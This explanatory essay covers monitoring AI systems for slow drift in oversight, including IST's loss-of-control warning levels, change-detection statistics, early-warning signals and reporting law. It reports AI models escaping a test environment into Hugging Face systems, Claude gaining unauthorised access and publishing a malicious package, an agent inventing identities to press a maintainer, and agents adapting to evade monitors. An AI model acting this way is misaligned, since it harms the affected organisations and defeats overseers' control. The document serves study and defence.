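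The monitor can also use this result. The best test in the game compares the likelihood of each answer under the original and the modified model. Harris and colleagues used this test to check whether companies that sell access to open-source models had secretly altered them. It detected hidden modifications faster than the natural alternatives while keeping false alarms under control, and it did not need to establish why the model had changed.

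The firm may still want to know which is happening, because the remedies differ. Secret audit dates restrain a system that would otherwise plan around them, but they do nothing about a habit that persists because nobody notices it. To help tell the two apart, the firm could run a randomised experiment, announcing a stricter alarm rule to the agents in some offices without enforcing it, and enforcing the rule in other offices without announcing it. If behaviour changes soon after the announcement alone, the agents are responding to what they know about the monitor. If it changes only where staff make more corrections, selection is the better explanation.

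When a system adapts to an alarm rule, the behaviour that remains is the kind most likely to go uncounted. AISI treats its counts of AI models cheating in its own tests as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts. If corrections remove mainly the attempts that the monitor can detect, the count will fall faster than the actual cheating. To measure the difference, people have to examine a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

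## From an alarm to a decision: warning levels and points of no return

An alarm about slow drift helps only if somebody knows how to respond and still has time to do so. Armed forces and intelligence agencies prepare by defining warning levels in advance. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published in February by the think tank IST, proposes a similar scheme for AI.

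### Seven indicators and six levels

The scheme uses a method that American analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. They listed the behaviours that would signal a threat, then looked for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call each such behaviour an indicator, so the word here means a type of behaviour, not a measured quantity.

Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation of people or other AI systems, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the real task), and a gradual weakening of safe behaviour. The warning level is set by the evidence for these indicators.

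| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No evidence of any indicator |
| 1, low | Evidence only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
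| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

All seven indicators describe an AI system that misbehaves. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which the system undermines its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it. But an obedient agent in an office where nobody reads its drafts any more may show none of the indicators. The scheme could therefore stay at Level 0 throughout the kind of drift that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

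### The summer incidents at Level 2

In August 2026, IST placed three cases at Level 2. In the first, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In the second, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the third, an agent in an AISI test invented online identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

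IST chose Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all three cases involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. The February table could support a higher level. IST matched the Hugging Face case to two indicators, which is a condition for Level 3, and the AISI case to three, which is a condition for Level 4. The table doesn't make clear whether meeting one Level 4 condition is enough. IST's lower rating is defensible, since the testers had switched off some safeguards and AISI found no resulting harm. Still, two careful analysts could apply the table to the same facts and reach ratings two levels apart.

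The words "isolated", "sporadic" and "widespread" are hard to apply because the table gives no rates, counting period, limit on false alarms or rule for lowering the level. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, sounds isolated. If agents in ordinary use misbehaved at that rate, ten million daily sessions would produce about 425 incidents. A level without a rate will also tend to rise as people use more agents, like the Loss of Control Observatory's count.

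### Level 3 as a measurable trigger

One condition for Level 3 is "multiple production incidents" with consistent patterns across deployments. To make this measurable, define an incident as a session in which an agent uses an account, machine or payment method outside its written permissions, and two independent reviewers confirm it. Suppose several companies together screen four million randomly chosen agent hours a week, and the normal rate is one incident per million hours. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling is then

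W(this week) = max(0, W(last week) + x log 2 − E)

where x is the number of incidents and E the expected number, here four. Level 3 begins when W reaches log 520, or 6.25, provided that the incidents since W last stood at zero come from at least three companies and no company accounts for more than half. False alarms then come at least ten years apart on average, if incidents are independent. If the rate doubles, W gains about 1.5 points a week, so the alarm takes about four weeks. The rule also needs a way down, such as six months with the rate back at its old level.

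There is also a good case for leaving room for judgement. A formula covers only what its designers anticipated, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list "unknown unknowns" among the main limits of any such scheme. If an agent copied itself to an outside server once, that would add only one to the count, but it might justify declaring an emergency. An adaptive adversary can also stay just below a published threshold.

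A sensible compromise is to let experts use their own judgement to raise the warning level above what the formula gives, but require them to publish their reasons for keeping it lower.

### Is there still time to respond?

A monitor succeeds only if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time left before the point of no return. In the benefits office, an auditor plants 50 faulty drafts a week and staff normally miss five. If their attention slips and weekly misses rise by about one a year, that is a ramp of 0.01 standard deviations a week, which the best test detects after about 72 weeks.

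The office then needs eight weeks to confirm the problem, 12 to agree on a remedy and pay for it, and 52 to retrain staff, bringing the total to 144 weeks. If it would take 156 weeks for the number of experienced people to fall too low to teach anyone else, the office finishes with 12 weeks to spare.

Reporting the results once a quarter could add 13 weeks to the delay, which would use up that entire margin. The 72 weeks is also only an estimate of the typical delay. Because of random variation, there is up to about a one-in-five chance that the alarm comes more than 12 weeks later than that.

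Because the response takes 72 weeks, an alarm must come by week 84 to leave enough time before the point of no return. By then the average number of misses has risen only from 5.0 to 6.8, which few managers would consider a crisis.

Testing with 200 planted drafts a week instead of 50 would bring the alarm forward by about 27 weeks. The office could save about as much time by agreeing on the remedy in advance and keeping a half-year training course ready. It should also sometimes try to do the work unaided, because nobody can know where the point of no return lies otherwise.

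Some AI incidents cause harm too quickly for people to decide how to respond, so the response must be automatic. In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed them in late July. Slow drift leaves people time to decide if they notice it.

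### How likely must a real change be?

The office also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Let C be the cost of a needless response, L the loss from failing to act on a real change, and p the probability that the change is real. Acting risks an average cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting risks pL. Acting is therefore better when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is fifty times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. This assumes the response would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a fifth of it, the threshold rises to about 9%.

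To use the rule, a monitor needs a probability, which CUSUM does not supply. The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this problem in 1961, according to *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013). The observer starts with a prior belief about when the change might come, and tries to minimize the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each period of delay. If a change that has not yet begun has the same chance of beginning each week, the best rule is to update the probability that it has begun after each observation and raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*).

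In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the update is

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio

where ρ is the weekly chance that the change begins. Take the six weekly order counts from the purchasing firm's first CUSUM, which ended at 238 against a normal average of 200. If a rise to 220 happens about once in ten years, ρ is about 0.2%. The probability of a real change is 1.2% after the third week, 3.3% after the fifth and 13% after the sixth. A firm with a 2% threshold would act in week five. By week six, the CUSUM was still well short of an alarm set for one false alarm in ten years.

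The final probability depends heavily on the prior. It is about 60% with ρ ten times larger and about 1.4% with ρ ten times smaller. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a prior that also allows for a change before monitoring began. A firm that put the chance of such a change at 5% would already be over the 2% threshold before it counted any orders. That may be the right conclusion for a firm with no records from before it adopted AI.

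The 2% rule also assumes the firm must act now or never. A firm that can look again next week risks only a week's extra harm by waiting, so it can usually require more evidence before acting. As the time left shrinks towards the response time, waiting another week could mean losing the chance to act, and the 2% rule becomes the right one.

Shiryaev's penalty counts every week of delay equally, but dependence may become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Halme and Koivunen describe a version by the engineer Vincent Poor in which the penalty for delay compounds. The best test is then close to an ordinary CUSUM with a small constant added to the total each week. For harm that compounds at 1% a week, the constant is about 0.01. In a test for a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, a normal week subtracts only 0.005 on average, so the total would climb even if nothing had changed. The rule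 would start to resemble a fixed schedule of inspections, which may be the better tool when harm grows faster than evidence.

### Cheap, reversible responses first

A low threshold produces many false alarms. With the 2% threshold and the same prior, the purchasing firm would get one about every four months, or nearly thirty for each real change. But it would detect a real rise about six weeks sooner than with a threshold that produces one false alarm in ten years.

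People who have investigated thirty false alarms may dismiss the next one without looking. The formula for the threshold doesn't account for this *alarm fatigue*. If staff stop responding, the firm pays for the alarms and still suffers the loss they were meant to prevent.

Much of the answer is to avoid a single, all-or-nothing response. Each possible response has its own cost and therefore its own threshold. Suppose that ignoring a real change would cost the firm £1 million:

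| Response | Cost if needless | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Require human approval of every order for a month | £20,000 | 2% |
| Suspend the agent for three months and hire buyers | £250,000 | 20% |
| Stop using agents for purchasing | £1 million | 50% |

The firm would require approvals in week five, when the probability is 3.3%, and would still not suspend the agent in week six, when it is 13%. Meanwhile, it could check the questionable orders against the production plan, which would soon raise or lower the probability. Software could impose the approval requirement automatically, so that it didn't depend on a manager believing the alarm.

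Reversible responses do little harm mainly because the firm can end them when the evidence improves. But staff who must suddenly approve 200 orders a week may rubber-stamp them, so the auditor should plant a few improper orders to see whether staff catch them. The restriction should have an end date, but the agent should also have to pass a test before the firm lifts it. Otherwise, the agent could wait it out.

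### Warning signs before a tipping point

All these rules trigger only after the indicator has moved. In some systems, the indicator's fluctuations may give warning before its average changes much. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence from lakes, fisheries, the climate and the brain.

The idea resembles a marble in a bowl. A knock moves the marble, and it rolls back. As a *tipping point* approaches, the bowl becomes flatter and the marble returns more slowly, which Scheffer and colleagues call critical slowing down. Each reading then resembles the one before it more closely (higher *autocorrelation*), and the effects of successive knocks pile up (higher variance). If a fraction a of each deviation remains at the next reading, the variance is

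σ² / (1 − a²)

where σ² is the variance of the knocks. When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the knocks are no bigger.

Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation increased before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and that variance in the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. They acknowledge false alarms and missed transitions, and ask whether the signals come early enough for anyone to act.

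Historical examples can make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards a tipping point. Even so, 266 populations collapsed by chance. These were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation, because a run of bad luck produces both. Someone who studies only past collapses will therefore find "warnings" in systems that were never deteriorating.

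Boettiger and Hastings also measured the error rates, in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). They fitted models to a simulated population, a water-flea experiment and an ice-core record, then generated many artificial histories from each. With false alarms held to 5%, rising variance caught 25%, 5.0% and 5.4% of the approaching transitions respectively, and the last two rates are about what random alarms would achieve. Fitting a model of the approaching transition caught 61%, 34% and 100%. However, this method requires the right kind of model, and the 100% came from the longest record, which had 121 readings, as many as a quarterly AI indicator would produce in thirty years.

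Other studies have found both missed collapses and false alarms. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that the usual signals can be absent before a collapse, even in fairly simple ecological models. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* adds that wildlife managers have no criterion for how large a change in the signal means collapse is imminent. Users of IST's scheme have much the same problem with the term "widespread".

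### Could dependence and weak oversight tip?

Dependence and oversight could form a system of this kind. Staff who rely on an AI get less practice at judging its work, so they catch fewer faults. The record of faults then looks cleaner, and managers cut the time for checking. A training course or an embarrassing mistake can restore staff's attention while enough skilled people remain, but beyond some point there may be nobody left who can tell that anything is wrong.

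A model from the research group EleutherAI describes a related feedback loop in AI development. It divides AI labour into a cooperative part, which helps people monitor AI, and an uncooperative part, which produces more of itself and finds ways to evade monitoring. Under the model's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5%, passes a danger line of 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour, and settles near 25%.

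In this model, failure is generally smooth, with no single moment when control passes from people to AI. Rising variance would then be a poor warning sign, because there may be no tipping point. Failure is smooth partly because the model holds its main rates constant, as EleutherAI acknowledges, and a sudden change in one of them could cause an abrupt failure.

In the model, low observed misbehaviour also proves little about how things will end. Of the simulated futures, 35% end well, meaning that the uncooperative share stays below 10%. That figure is 79% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour reaches five times human labour, and 22% if it is higher. For every future that ends well, there is another that ends badly even though its observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the first's.

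With a 2% threshold, these figures would not change the decision. Even the more favorable reading leaves a 21% chance of a bad outcome, so a cheap and effective response is justified either way. The reading matters only for responses that cost at least about a quarter as much as the loss they would prevent. EleutherAI partly had to guess the ranges behind these percentages, but the gap between 21% and 2% leaves plenty of room for error.

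Speed may matter more than precision here. In a quarter of the simulated futures where the uncooperative share ends above 20%, it passes that level within about five months of AI labour matching human labour. In those cases, an annual report followed by a year of consultation would come far too late. EleutherAI therefore recommends that industry and governments build the capacity to respond quickly and forcefully.

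EleutherAI thinks its model might be adapted to gradual disempowerment but has not tried it. For an ordinary office, testing recovery directly looks more promising than either the model or a search for rising variance. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a small, deliberate disturbance can show how quickly a system recovers without pushing it past its tipping point. The benefits office could switch off its AI for one day every quarter and record how long staff take to clear the backlog. If recovery takes two days one year, four the next and nine the year after, with a similar caseload, the office is becoming less able to cope. It would learn this without decades of data, and staff would get some practice at working without the AI.

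### Who has to report a trend?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States concern single incidents or the risks of particular systems. They do not require anyone to report or act on a slow rise in dependence on AI or a decline in human oversight across society.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a trend over time, but the law prescribes no indicator, baseline or alarm.

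The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents and possible remedies. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, will make providers collect data on how each system performs throughout its life. This data could show when a product is getting worse, but not when a product works so well that its users forget how to manage without it.

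The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss of control, among other incidents. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the bill's definition of loss of control covers systems that disobey instructions, exceed their intended scope or subvert oversight. The bill has not become law, and its definition probably would not cover an obedient system that people no longer supervise.

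Voluntary commitments come closer to requiring action. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and they apply to its models, not to how much society has come to rely on those models.

A legal duty to report trends already exists for medical devices. Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain problems, even if no single case is serious. They must specify the expected rate, the method and the observation period in advance.

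A similar rule for AI could require suppliers of agents to name a few indicators, such as the share of binding actions taken without human approval, and to report when a pre-agreed test raises an alarm. The rule would also need a deadline for acting on the alarm. This could be eight working days, as it is for England's maternity units, and in that time the supplier would have to explain why the share rose or restore the earlier level of human approval.
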